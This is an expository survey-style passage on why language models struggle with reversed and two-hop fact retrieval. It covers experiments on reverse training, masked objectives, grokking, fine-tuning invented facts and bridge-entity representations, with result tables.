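Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, added a reversed copy of every training text. They tried reversing the word order, both throughout the text and with names and other entities kept whole, so that "Anya Briar Forger" still reads forwards. The table gives the results for the invented biographies when the questions were mixed into pretraining.

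| Training text | Full name from all six attributes | Last name from all six attributes | Full name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| With copies reversed word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| With copies reversed but entities kept whole | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Reversing the text while keeping entities whole made inverse search work, but only for the full name. The model could write "Anya Briar Forger" but not "Forger" alone, another case of partial retrieval. With word-by-word reversal, it could write the last name alone but not the full name, because "Forger" then came first. The birth date alone was never enough to retrieve the name. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name came near the end of the reversed biographies, so the model had associated it with all the attributes together rather than with any one of them.

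Gains on real facts were small. A model with 1.4 billion weights, pretrained partly on reversed text, could name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent 3.6% of the time, up from 0.9%. Reversal can also make a model treat one-way relations as if they ran both ways, as though "Alice likes Bob" meant that Bob likes Alice. This often happened when Kitouni and colleagues reversed entities in a test with such relations, but marking the reversed text with special tokens removed the problem.

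Training on reversed text probably wouldn't help the model answer city-first questions. A reversed copy of Anya's biography puts "Menlo Park" before "Meta Platforms", but also before "Anya Briar Forger". The model would learn to predict the employer from the city and the name from both, but it would still get no practice at predicting the city from the name alone.

Another option is to train the model to predict the next token and a few after it at the same time, which Allen-Zhu and Li suggest for partial retrieval without reporting a test. Just before "October 2, 1996", a model that predicts four tokens ahead would have to predict the year before seeing the month or day, which is the practice it lacks, if its tokeniser keeps the year whole. In Anya's biography, "Menlo" comes about eight tokens after the point where the model has to predict "Meta", so the method would help with city-first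 questions only if the model predicted at least that far ahead.

The most general remedy is to train without a fixed direction. Kitouni and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens in each text, from none to all, and trained the model to predict them from the rest. On a toy task with pairs of keys and values, models trained left to right scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards, while models trained with random hiding scored 100% both ways. On invented biographies of 10,000 people, random hiding raised accuracy at naming a person from a birth date from 0% to 68%. It helped less on real text. On questions about Wikipedia passages, small models trained from scratch scored 7.9% backwards with random hiding and 4.3% without it, but random hiding lowered their forward score from 14% to 11%.

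Nie and colleagues used much the same objective to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights. On the Chinese poems, it gave the next line 48.8% of the time and the preceding line 42.4%. It did better than GPT-4o on preceding lines but much worse on next lines. The weaker forward result may be partly due to LLaDA's smaller training set. Filling in arbitrary gaps is also a harder task than predicting the next token, and Kitouni and colleagues' models kept improving on backward questions long after they had mastered forward ones.

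In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined how such training changes a model internally. It helped models answer reversed questions only if it sometimes hid the first entity of a fact and made the model predict it. Accuracy fell to 0% in all three tests where that entity was never hidden. Even in models that could answer reversed questions, the internal representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably identify the link between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model stores each direction as a separate entry.

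Training without a fixed direction should therefore repair city-first questions, provided that it often enough hides the employer and the city together while leaving the name visible. If each were a single token and the hidden share r were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of this would be

∫₀¹ r² (1 − r) dr = 1/12,

or about 8% of the times the model read the biography. It would be lower for names several tokens long, but a model that reads each biography hundreds of times would still get some practice. This is a prediction and not a result, since Kitouni and colleagues' test on biographies used names and birth dates, not employers and cities.

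## Pretraining experiments that require chaining or computing

Allen-Zhu and Li's best models could recall almost anyone's birth month or major, but they struggled to work anything out from those facts without writing them down first. The models could recall each fact from the person's name alone, so the order of the training text can't explain this. The difficulty comes after recall, when a model has to compute something from a fact or use it to find another one.

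### Computing on a stored fact

To study computing, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person to answer questions that need a small calculation. One question was whether a person's birth month is even. Others involved two people, such as whether Anya was born later in the year than Sabrina, and by how many months. The researchers also gave each of the 100 majors an invented "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked which of two people had the luckier major. The biographies never mention these scores, so the models had to learn them from the fine-tuning questions. As before, the test questions were about people who hadn't appeared in fine-tuning.

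In separate runs, half of the fine-tuning examples included a hint, a very short chain of thought. For the question about Anya's and Sabrina's birth months, the hint was "October; September". At test time, a marker indicated whether the model should write a hint or answer directly.

| Question (people in fine-tuning) | Guessing | Direct answer, trained without hints | Direct answer, trained with hints | Answer after writing a hint |
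|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? (10,000) | 50.0% | 75.9% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? (50,000) | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Was one person born later in the year? (50,000) | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| How many months apart? (50,000) | 8.3% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 95.4% |
| Is one person's major luckier? (50,000) | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier? (50,000) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

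A model that could recall the month and then apply a rule to it would only need to learn which of the twelve months are even, so a few dozen examples should be enough. After training on 10,000 people, the model's accuracy was only about halfway between chance and perfect. It reached 95.3% after 50,000, so a transformer can learn to do this directly, but very inefficiently. Accuracy on ranking majors stayed near chance even when Allen-Zhu and Li used 5 million people, over 2.5 million fine-tuning examples and a model about 5.5 times as large.

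Training with hints barely improved direct answers, and it made answers about the number of months apart slightly worse. When the models wrote a hint, most of their remaining errors came from recalling the wrong fact. Padding the answer with "dot dot dot dot" made no noticeable difference, so these models seem to have needed the written fact, not just more positions to compute at.

After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model could directly give the luckiness score of a person's major 91.7% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to take a second step. Allen-Zhu and Li treat this as rephrasing, but it is also a chain from the person to the major to the score. Each major came up about 500 times in fine-tuning, so the model had a lot of practice going from an unwritten major to its score. However, when asked for the remainder after dividing the score by 5, which also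 depends only on the major, the model was right 31.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Perhaps replacing one name with another only requires a change near the model's output, while sorting 100 majors into five groups requires a real computation on the recalled fact.

Wang and colleagues had much more success with comparisons. Their attributes had 20 possible values rather than 100. They also put roughly 130,000 comparisons in the main training data and kept training long after the model had learned them. The near-chance results for majors therefore probably reflect both the difficulty of the task and how Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models.

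### Friends and enemies

Chaining is harder in one respect, because the model has to look up a fact about someone the question doesn't name. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this by giving each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy. They could then ask a model, for example, where Marcus Halloway's friend was born. The friend, Delia Crane, is the bridge entity.

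Karmim and colleagues split 100,000 people into two groups of 50,000, and everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group. The pretraining text included five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person. For one group, the exposed people, it also included two-hop statements like "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The unexposed people never appeared in a two-hop statement in any role. The researchers trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on this text, fine-tuned them on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed people.

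Without any two-hop text in pretraining, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about both groups but only about 1% of two-hop questions, no better than always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA didn't improve answers about the unexposed people, because the model then forgot even the single facts about them.

Karmim and colleagues next tried nine kinds of extra text. Some used ordinary sentences, and others used triples in the style of RDF (Resource Description Framework), a standard format for structured data. Some left out the friend's name, and others included it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". They repeated everything with a Llama-style model of the same size. The table gives accuracy on two-hop questions.

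| Extra pretraining text | Exposed people, GPT-2 | Exposed people, Llama design | Unexposed people, both designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 1–2% |
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Sentences without the friend's name | 54% | 69% | 1–2% |
| Sentences with the friend's name | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Triples without the friend's name | 71% | 77% | 1% |
| Triples with the friend's name | 2% | 2% | 2% |
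| Both kinds of triple | 69% | 74% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 58% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence and triple | 76% | 78% | 1% |
| All of these, plus single facts as triples | 71% | 77% | 1% |

Poor recall could explain some of the failures on unexposed people. Two-hop text made up 70% of each training batch, which left less room for biographies, and in one GPT-2 run single-fact accuracy for unexposed people fell to 40%. But the Llama-style model trained on the same format correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people and only 1% of two-hop questions.

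Text that names the friend doesn't help by itself because it makes the answer too easy to predict. When the model has to predict "Ashford", "Delia Crane" has just appeared in the text, and the model has already learned where she was born. The loss is close to zero, so training does little to teach the model to predict "Ashford" from "Marcus Halloway's friend" alone. The same thing happened with fixed-order biographies, where the model could always predict the city from the employer. If the sentence leaves out the friend's name, the model has to predict the city under the same conditions as in the test. Combining both kinds of text raised accuracy on sentences from 54% to 68% with GPT-2 but lowered it from 69% to 58% with the Llama design.

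The 76% may not be evidence of chaining, though. The test questions were new to fine-tuning, but the pretraining text could already have contained the answers. A model that has read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer the question from that sentence without identifying Delia Crane. The sentences without friends' names added about 70 million tokens, easily enough to cover every two-hop fact about 50,000 people. The best GPT-2 model also got only 60% right on questions where it could answer both parts separately, compared with 76% overall. A model that was chaining should do better when it knows both parts. No model got above about 2% on three-hop questions, such as ones about a friend's enemy's birthday.

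Karmim and colleagues suggest that the extra text created associations for particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. Their experiment is good evidence that models fail at two-hop questions without exposure, but weaker evidence that exposure teaches chaining.

### What very long training produces

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their models only on combinations of facts that had never appeared together in training. Their invented world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact on its own, along with two-hop facts built from only 95% of the single facts, so the other 5% were never used in one.

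After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training data right but no more than 9.2% of new combinations of the familiar facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and accuracy on new combinations slowly rose to almost perfect, taking roughly 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data had. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

To find out what had changed, they swapped hidden states between questions, repeating the test at different stages of training. When the long improvement began, the middle layers already encoded the bridge entity, but replacing it had little effect on the answer. The model was probably recalling a memorised answer to each two-hop question. With more training, the upper layers learned to use the bridge entity to look up the second fact, and the answer came to depend on that entity.

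Wang and colleagues explain this change by how much each method has to store. Suppose there are N single facts in the chains and φ times as many two-hop facts in the training data. A model that memorises everything has to store

N + φN = (1 + φ)N facts.

A model that chains needs to store each of the N single facts at most twice, once in its lower layers and once in its upper layers, for a total of at most 2N facts. Memorising requires storing 8.2N facts when φ = 7.2. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that store less. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner, as this explanation predicts.

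A higher ratio also sped up generalization. With φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities without changing the ratio made no real difference, so the mix of single and two-hop facts seems to matter more than the amount of data. However, these ratios are very high. In this world, about 19 familiar facts can follow each first step, so training covered about 38% of all possible two-hop facts at a ratio of 7.2 and about 95% at a ratio of 18.

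After 2 million training steps, the model still gave no correct answers to questions about facts that had never been chained. This also fits the storage argument, since nothing in training made it worth using capacity to store a copy of those facts in the upper layers.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, based on models that share weights between layers. On familiar facts, these models followed the same internal path before and after grokking, and long training mainly brought memorised facts into that path. Some models grokked without learning a general method for chaining, so high accuracy on new combinations doesn't guarantee that a model can chain facts it learns later.

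### Why the second fact needs exposure

In Wang and colleagues' hardest questions, neither fact had been part of a chain in training, so accuracy alone can't show which one caused the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the two positions separately. Its models first memorised the training data, then learned new combinations of facts they had already seen in chains. Later, they learned to start from a fact that had never been in a chain, as long as the second fact was familiar as a second step. They never learned to use a never-chained fact as the second step, even when the first fact was familiar as a first step.

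A model might have read about Anya only in a plain statement that she works for Meta. It could still name the city where her employer is based if its training had included questions about other people that required it to get from Meta to Menlo Park when the question didn't name Meta. Without that practice, it would fail even if it knew where Meta is based.

Ye and colleagues checked this by training models on questions that never used certain facts as the second step. The models then failed on questions that needed those facts as second steps, even though they had used the same facts as first steps. They did as well as before on everything else. The more often a fact appeared as a second step in training, the sooner the models learned to use it that way. More surprisingly, models trained only on two-hop questions, without the single facts, still learned to answer new combinations, but more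 slowly.

First steps carry over more easily because a single fact and a two-hop question can start with the same words. In these experiments, a fact about Anya's employer and a question about the employer's city both begin with "Anya" and "employer". The model's hidden state at "employer" depends only on the text up to that point, so it is the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues therefore consider success with unfamiliar first steps a side effect of this overlap rather than true generalisation. The success was also fragile, appearing when 80% of the facts took part in chains but not when 50% or 30% did.

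This changes how to read the friend and enemy results. The unexposed people had only unexposed friends, so every two-hop question about them needed an unfamiliar second step. A model might be able to answer questions about an unexposed person whose friend was exposed, but Karmim and colleagues kept the groups apart, so they couldn't test this.

Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry and reduced it in two ways. First, they trained only the upper layers on the unfamiliar facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens, which substantially improved accuracy without any new two-hop examples. Second, they used their looped design, which runs hidden states through the same layers twice. Its accuracy was 97% when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 84% when both were. On sentences built from Wikidata, a database of real facts, its accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

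Exposure also matters to some extent for models that write out their steps. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on every fact on its own but used only some facts in worked examples. The models handled the remaining facts better after training on a mixture of single facts and worked examples than on worked examples alone. Learning a fact on its own can therefore help with written chains that use it, although it did not help with the second step of a direct answer.

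### Longer chains

Longer chains need far more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, using 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They arranged the people in five tiers, so that each relation led from a person to someone in the next tier. They trained GPT-2 models on a profile of every person and a sample of chained questions, then tested them on new questions about the same people. The table shows how many training questions the models needed to answer more than 80% of the new ones correctly.

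| Steps in the chain | Possible questions | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (the only amount tried) |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

When the number of three-step training questions doubled from 100,000 to 200,000, the model's accuracy on new questions rose from 4.9% to 94.6%. On a smaller dataset with 250 people and 10 relations, three-step questions required five times as much data as two-step questions, and four-step questions required 20 times as much.

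The task needed so much data mainly because there are 20ᵏ possible combinations of relations for a chain of k steps. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the model could learn four-step chains from just 20,000 questions, even though it still had to look up four facts.

The order of training also mattered. When the model learned two-step questions first, then three-step and then four-step ones, it needed only 40,000 three-step questions or 100,000 four-step ones, in addition to the easier questions. Mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped much less. This suggests that the model can build longer chains from shorter ones once it has learned the shorter ones properly.

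Yao and colleagues also prove that longer chains need more layers in the worst case, if attention doesn't depend on which person the chain starts from. Their bound is

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where L is the number of layers, p the number of bits of precision, d the size of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. In practice this bound is extremely weak. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer for any chain of realistic length. Any practical need for more layers has to come from how models learn to chain, with one lookup after another, and not from this limit.

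### Small models and invented text

These results may not apply to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger and learn from the web. Karmim and colleagues respond that accuracy on unexposed people stayed at about 1% as they increased the model from 124 million to 774 million weights. They also argue that more weights can't make up for a missing training signal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned faster but failed on the same questions, and Yao and colleagues found that the need for data persisted up to 770 million weights.

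These replies are convincing for small models, but we can infer little about a thousandfold increase in size from a sixfold one. Karmim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with up to 175 billion weights often failed to combine facts they had learned. But those models failed less consistently than the ones Karmim's team trained, which almost always failed with unexposed people. Large models answer some two-hop questions directly, and they were trained on far more varied text.

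*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later paper in the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's, reports tests of models with up to 8 billion weights, pretrained on up to 1 trillion tokens of real text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that required combining two of these facts. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Because the facts were in the prompt, the result doesn't directly concern facts stored in the models' weights, but it suggests that ordinary pretraining gives models of this size little practice at chaining.

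Some features of the artificial text do not matter much. When Wang and colleagues gave entities two-token names, so that different entities could share a first or last name, grokking took longer but still happened. They also defend using artificial text more broadly, arguing that firm conclusions about an artificial setting are more valuable than doubtful ones about a realistic setting. Ye and colleagues more cautiously describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large models, which probably combine facts in more complicated ways.

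Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that many of these studies, including Wang and colleagues', trained models to predict only the answer, while real language models learn to predict every token. They tried both methods on an ordinary eight-layer transformer and two looped designs. With either method, no model correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions about facts that were never chained in training. The failure therefore doesn't depend on training models to predict only the answer.

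Success may depend on whether the model is trained only on answers or on every token. Zhang and Chen built a looped model that passes the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as an ordinary input token. When they trained it only on answers, it got almost all of the two-step questions right. When they trained it on every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the training run. The model could still recall both facts, but it no longer carried out the second step reliably.

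Zhang and Chen's simpler looped model failed, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' success. One likely reason for the failure is that the model had only two or four two-hop examples per single fact, while the successful experiment had about seven.

### Whether ordinary text could provide the exposure

Related facts often appear in the same document on the web, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this could replace deliberate two-hop training. Their results suggest that appearing together isn't enough. "Anya works for Meta, which has its headquarters in Menlo Park" names the bridge entity before the city, just like the text that failed to help. Text would be more useful if the model had to predict the city before seeing the company's name. Journalists often write sentences like this, such as "Anya joined Menlo Park-based Meta" or "Anya's employer is moving out of Menlo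 Park".

If Ye and colleagues' results carry over to larger models, a model also wouldn't need to see a sentence like this about every person. It would need to see enough of them about Meta's employees to learn Menlo Park as a second step, which it could then use for Anya too. Models are most likely to see such sentences about well-known companies, countries and people, which writers often refer to indirectly. This would fit Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B did better when it already knew the second fact from pretraining than when both facts were new.

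The amount of exposure is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues' models saw a large share of all possible two-hop facts, many times over. Web text contains only a tiny share of the chains one could build from its facts, and developers usually train on most of it only a few times. But real text uses some relations much more than others, and Yao and colleagues found that a model needs much less data when there are fewer combinations of relations to learn. A model might therefore learn common chains, such as the capital of the country where someone was born, without being able to combine arbitrary facts.

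Researchers could test this by varying how often invented biographies use phrases like "Menlo Park-based Meta", then asking the model about employees whose own biographies never use such phrases.

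## Fine-tuning experiments with newly taught facts

The small models in the pretraining experiments were trained only on invented text, so they may have lacked skills that a full-sized model learns from the web. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because researchers can teach invented facts to a model that is already pretrained, then test whether it can combine them. Balesni and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind.

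### Two invented facts

The main dataset has 693 chains, each consisting of an invented person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names look odd because the researchers wanted each to be a single token. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity.

The web has no information about where Russ's spouse was born, so a model can't have memorised the answer during pretraining. The names also don't help it guess, whereas a real person's surname might suggest a country. If a model gives the right city clearly more often than chance, and the two facts never appeared together in training, it must have combined them.

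For 450 of the chains, the fine-tuning data included both facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought. These worked examples gave the models practice at the task. For the other 243, the data included only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question came in 30 wordings, so the training set had

(450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580

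question-and-answer pairs. The models read each pair once.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on new facts. The models recalled the individual facts and did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out their steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when writing out its steps, perhaps because OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches new facts to the larger model less well.

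Confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the failure. Every test prompt included 20 worked examples, and the researchers let Llama and Qwen choose only among cities that were answers in the test.

Accuracy could still miss some progress, because a model might make the right city ten times as likely as before and still prefer a wrong one. To check for this, the researchers compared Llama's and Qwen's loss on the right answers with their loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. A model that had learned anything about which city went with which question would have a lower loss on the right answers than on the shuffled ones. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training.

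Leaving out the chain-of-thought examples, or all of the two-hop examples, made Llama's written reasoning much worse, but its direct answers stayed at chance. The worked examples had therefore helped the model combine facts only when it wrote out the steps.

The fine-tuning data may not have done much to encourage learning to chain facts. According to Wang and colleagues' storage argument, chaining reliably saves capacity only when two-hop facts outnumber single facts. Here the 450 worked chains contain 900 single facts and only 450 two-hop facts, so a model saves little or nothing by learning to chain. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but add that the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts may not be high enough in ordinary pretraining text either.

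### Attempts to make the model chain

Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways of helping Llama 3 8B. In the first, they trained facts about spouses into layers 0 to 12 and facts about birth cities into layers 12 to 24, then trained all the layers on the two-hop examples. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

The wrong layer order therefore wasn't the only obstacle. But the facts may still have been in the wrong layers, because the second fact has to be both in a later layer than the first and in a layer where the model would retrieve it.

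The other attempt targeted the bridge entity. While the model trained on two-hop questions, the researchers added a second term to its loss:

L = L_LM + c × L_aux.

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss and c is a small constant. L_aux depends on the hidden state after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse". In one version, L_aux is low if the model's output step would turn that hidden state into the word "Hay". In the other, it is low if the hidden state resembles the embedding of "Hay", the vector that enters the first layer when the model reads the word.

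Neither version improved direct answers. L_aux fell to zero on the training questions, but on the test questions it stayed close to the value expected from guessing. The model had memorised the right hidden state for each training question but hadn't learned to find the spouse of anyone else.

The result shows that the model doesn't easily learn a general first step even when training rewards that step directly. But it provides little evidence about whether a model could take the second step if the first one worked, because the right bridge entity hardly ever appeared in the hidden states during the test. The added loss also didn't reward the model for using the bridge entity after finding it.

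### Two facts in one document

Direct answers improved when the two facts in each chain appeared in the same training document, with the marriage before the birthplace. Llama 3 8B then got some of the held-out questions right.

The model probably isn't chaining the two facts here. "Russ" now comes shortly before "Showing" in every document about him, so training can link the two words directly, and the model can answer without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues give much the same explanation for why this version was easier.

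Separating the two facts with sentences about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Separating them with facts about three other couples reduced accuracy to about 5%, and using ten other couples reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed a little better than chance. These results don't show chaining either, because a model that remembered only which four cities were in Russ's document could pick one at random and be right 25% of the time.

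Somewhat surprisingly, this training text helped, even though Karmim and colleagues gained almost nothing from sentences that named the bridge entity. The results may differ because Llama was learning both facts at once, over only 30 wordings. Until Llama has learned where Hay was born, "Russ" is just as useful as "Hay" for predicting "Showing".

### Two facts in the prompt

Balesni and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning by putting the facts in the prompt. The prompt contained the two facts the model needed and the facts from ten other chains, in random order. Llama could answer some two-hop questions directly. This task is easier because the model's attention layers can read both facts from the text, so it doesn't have to find either one in its MLP layers. Still, the result shows that the same model that failed on facts in its weights has at least some ability to combine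 facts.

Pretraining doesn't always produce even that ability. The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, published in November 2026, used models that had only been pretrained. A prompt might give Beth's birth year, say that Dan was born in the same year, and ask for Dan's birth year.

After training on 1 trillion tokens, only the 8-billion-weight transformers did noticeably better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. They scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. In a companion test without unrelated text, every model was at least 99% accurate at repeating a birth year that the prompt stated directly, so the difficult step was following the link from Dan to Beth. Using other wordings or kinds of facts didn't help.

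The order of the statements should have made this easy. Beth's birth year comes before the statement that Dan was born in the same year, so the model could link the year to Dan as it processes that statement, well before the question. It would then need only one lookup to answer.

Llama 3 8B is about the same size as the largest of these models, but it was trained on roughly 15 times as much text and then trained further as an assistant. Either difference could explain why it did better, and the two tests also differ in their questions and scoring. Whatever the reason, models seem to have to learn to chain facts in a prompt, even though they have attention layers. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* recommends including simple two-hop examples from early in pretraining, which fits the evidence from invented biographies that models need to be trained on chains.

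### One invented fact and one real one

The most informative experiment combines a new fact with one that the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B 18 sets of 20 facts, each linking an invented person to something real. For example, the fictional Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at a particular bridge. The two-hop question asks which city that bridge is in, which the model could only have learned in pretraining. (In this case the bridge entity happens to be an actual bridge.)

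Llama recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. If it could combine every pair of facts that it knew, its accuracy on the two-hop questions would be about

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64.

Multiplying the two figures is normally valid only if errors on one fact are unrelated to errors on the other. This condition hardly matters here, because the model almost never got the first fact wrong.

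The model's actual accuracy was about 20%. This is good evidence that the model can chain facts, since no document has ever linked Zara to a city, but it is less than a third of what the model's knowledge would allow. If layer order were the only problem and half of the pairs were in the wrong order, the model would still get about 32%.

Some of the 20% accuracy could come from guessing common answers, such as a large city. A model that had only learned which answers were common would do equally well on the right answers and on shuffled ones, so the researchers again compared the loss on the two. The model's advantage over shuffled answers varied a lot with the type of entity, as did its accuracy, so the 20% average combines quite different results.

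One reason could be that a model can recall a fact without being able to draw new inferences from it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such facts "inert" and distinguishes them from "active" facts, which support new inferences after fine-tuning. Facts that a linear function could read from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning were more likely to be active. This test predicted which facts were active better than whether the model could recall them. The study tested statistical inferences rather than two-hop ones, so its results are only suggestive here.

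### When an answer has to become a starting point

Balesni and colleagues suggest that direct answers fail because the bridge entity is the output of the first fact and the input to the second. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training shapes its hidden state to produce the word "Hay". When the model learns where Hay was born, it starts from the hidden state it has after reading "Hay". Training doesn't require these two states to be alike, but to answer directly, the model has to use the first as if it were the second. In a chain of thought, it writes "Hay" and reads it back, so it has the state it needs to recall the second fact.

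*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself let models trained on artificial two-hop tasks answer new two-hop questions. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a matching result for a simplified transformer. The added examples align the model's representations of an entity as an output and as an input, which are otherwise nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated). The model needs this alignment to answer two-hop questions.

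However, this explanation doesn't account for the mixed experiment. Llama learned Zara's workplace the same way it learned Russ's spouse, as a word to produce at the end of an answer. If that were enough to make the bridge entity unusable, the model should have failed in both cases.

The explanation could still be right if the mismatch is a matter of degree. A famous bridge's name appears thousands of times in pretraining, both as input and as a prediction target, and ordinary text often repeats a name soon after introducing it. This may give the model something like the identity examples. The model gets no such exposure to Hay's name, which appears in only two kinds of fact.

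Shi tested the idea by changing how the model learns the new fact. Let h be the model's hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "Zara's workplace", at a chosen layer. Let e be the original model's hidden state at the same layer when it reads the name of the actual bridge in a neutral sentence. Shi added the following term to the loss:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

One loss term is zero when the phrase and the name produce the same hidden state. Another kept the hidden states for other people from changing. The training data contained no two-hop questions. The table gives results on the mixed test, including those from Shi's repeat of the two added losses from the earlier study.

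| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Hidden state should resemble the input embedding | 17% | 11% |
| Hidden state should predict the entity's name | 22% | 20% |
| Hidden state should match the model's own reading of the name (Shi) | 49% | 41% |
| No chaining needed, since the question names the entity | 67% | 66% |

This is strong evidence that the form of the bridge entity causes most of the loss in the mixed case. It also suggests that the earlier added losses had the wrong targets. The second lookup uses the representation of the name that the model has built by the middle layers, not the vector that enters the first layer or the one that produces a word at the last.

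Ordinary fine-tuning may succeed some of the time because it happens to leave some facts in a usable form, as Shi's results on a related task suggest. Models learned altered facts about real people, such as a new nationality, and then had to name the head of state of the person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning and two similar methods, the hidden state for "the person's country" sometimes resembled the new country and sometimes the old one. The models answered 36 to 45% of the questions correctly when it resembled the new country in most of the layers that matter, and 14 to 24% otherwise.

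It is still unknown whether the same mismatch explains the complete failure on two invented facts. Shi's method cannot test this, because it copies the original model's representation of a real entity, and the original model was never trained on any text about Hay.

### How pretraining prepares a model for new facts

A model can use a new fact only if it already has some way of using facts like it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied where this ability comes from. They taught invented facts to OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Some were the first fact in a chain, for example, that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the test asked what language people speak in his city. Others were the second fact, for example, that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the test asked for the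 mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

The researchers scored the model by the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, counting from zero. A perfect model scores 0, and random guessing averages 9.5. They then repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers frozen.

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
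| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (nothing learned) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly whenever some layers could still learn. But a fact stored only in the last 8 layers was of little use as a first step, and a fact stored only in the first 24 layers was of little use as a second step. This is some of the clearest support for the layer-order argument, because the researchers changed only where a fact was stored.

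It also raises a doubt about the earlier attempt to put facts in the right order. Balesni and colleagues trained the second facts into layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers. If Llama works like OLMo, a new fact in those layers is useful mainly as a first step. Training the second facts into the last 8 layers would be a better test.

Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use stored facts when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose it has learned that a person lives in Tokyo, and is then trained on the statement that people in that person's city speak Japanese. It can memorise the new statement, or it can learn to get from the stored city to the language. The second option creates a mechanism that also works for people it learns about later. If the consequence comes before the fact, the model has no stored city to start from,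 so it can only memorise the statement.

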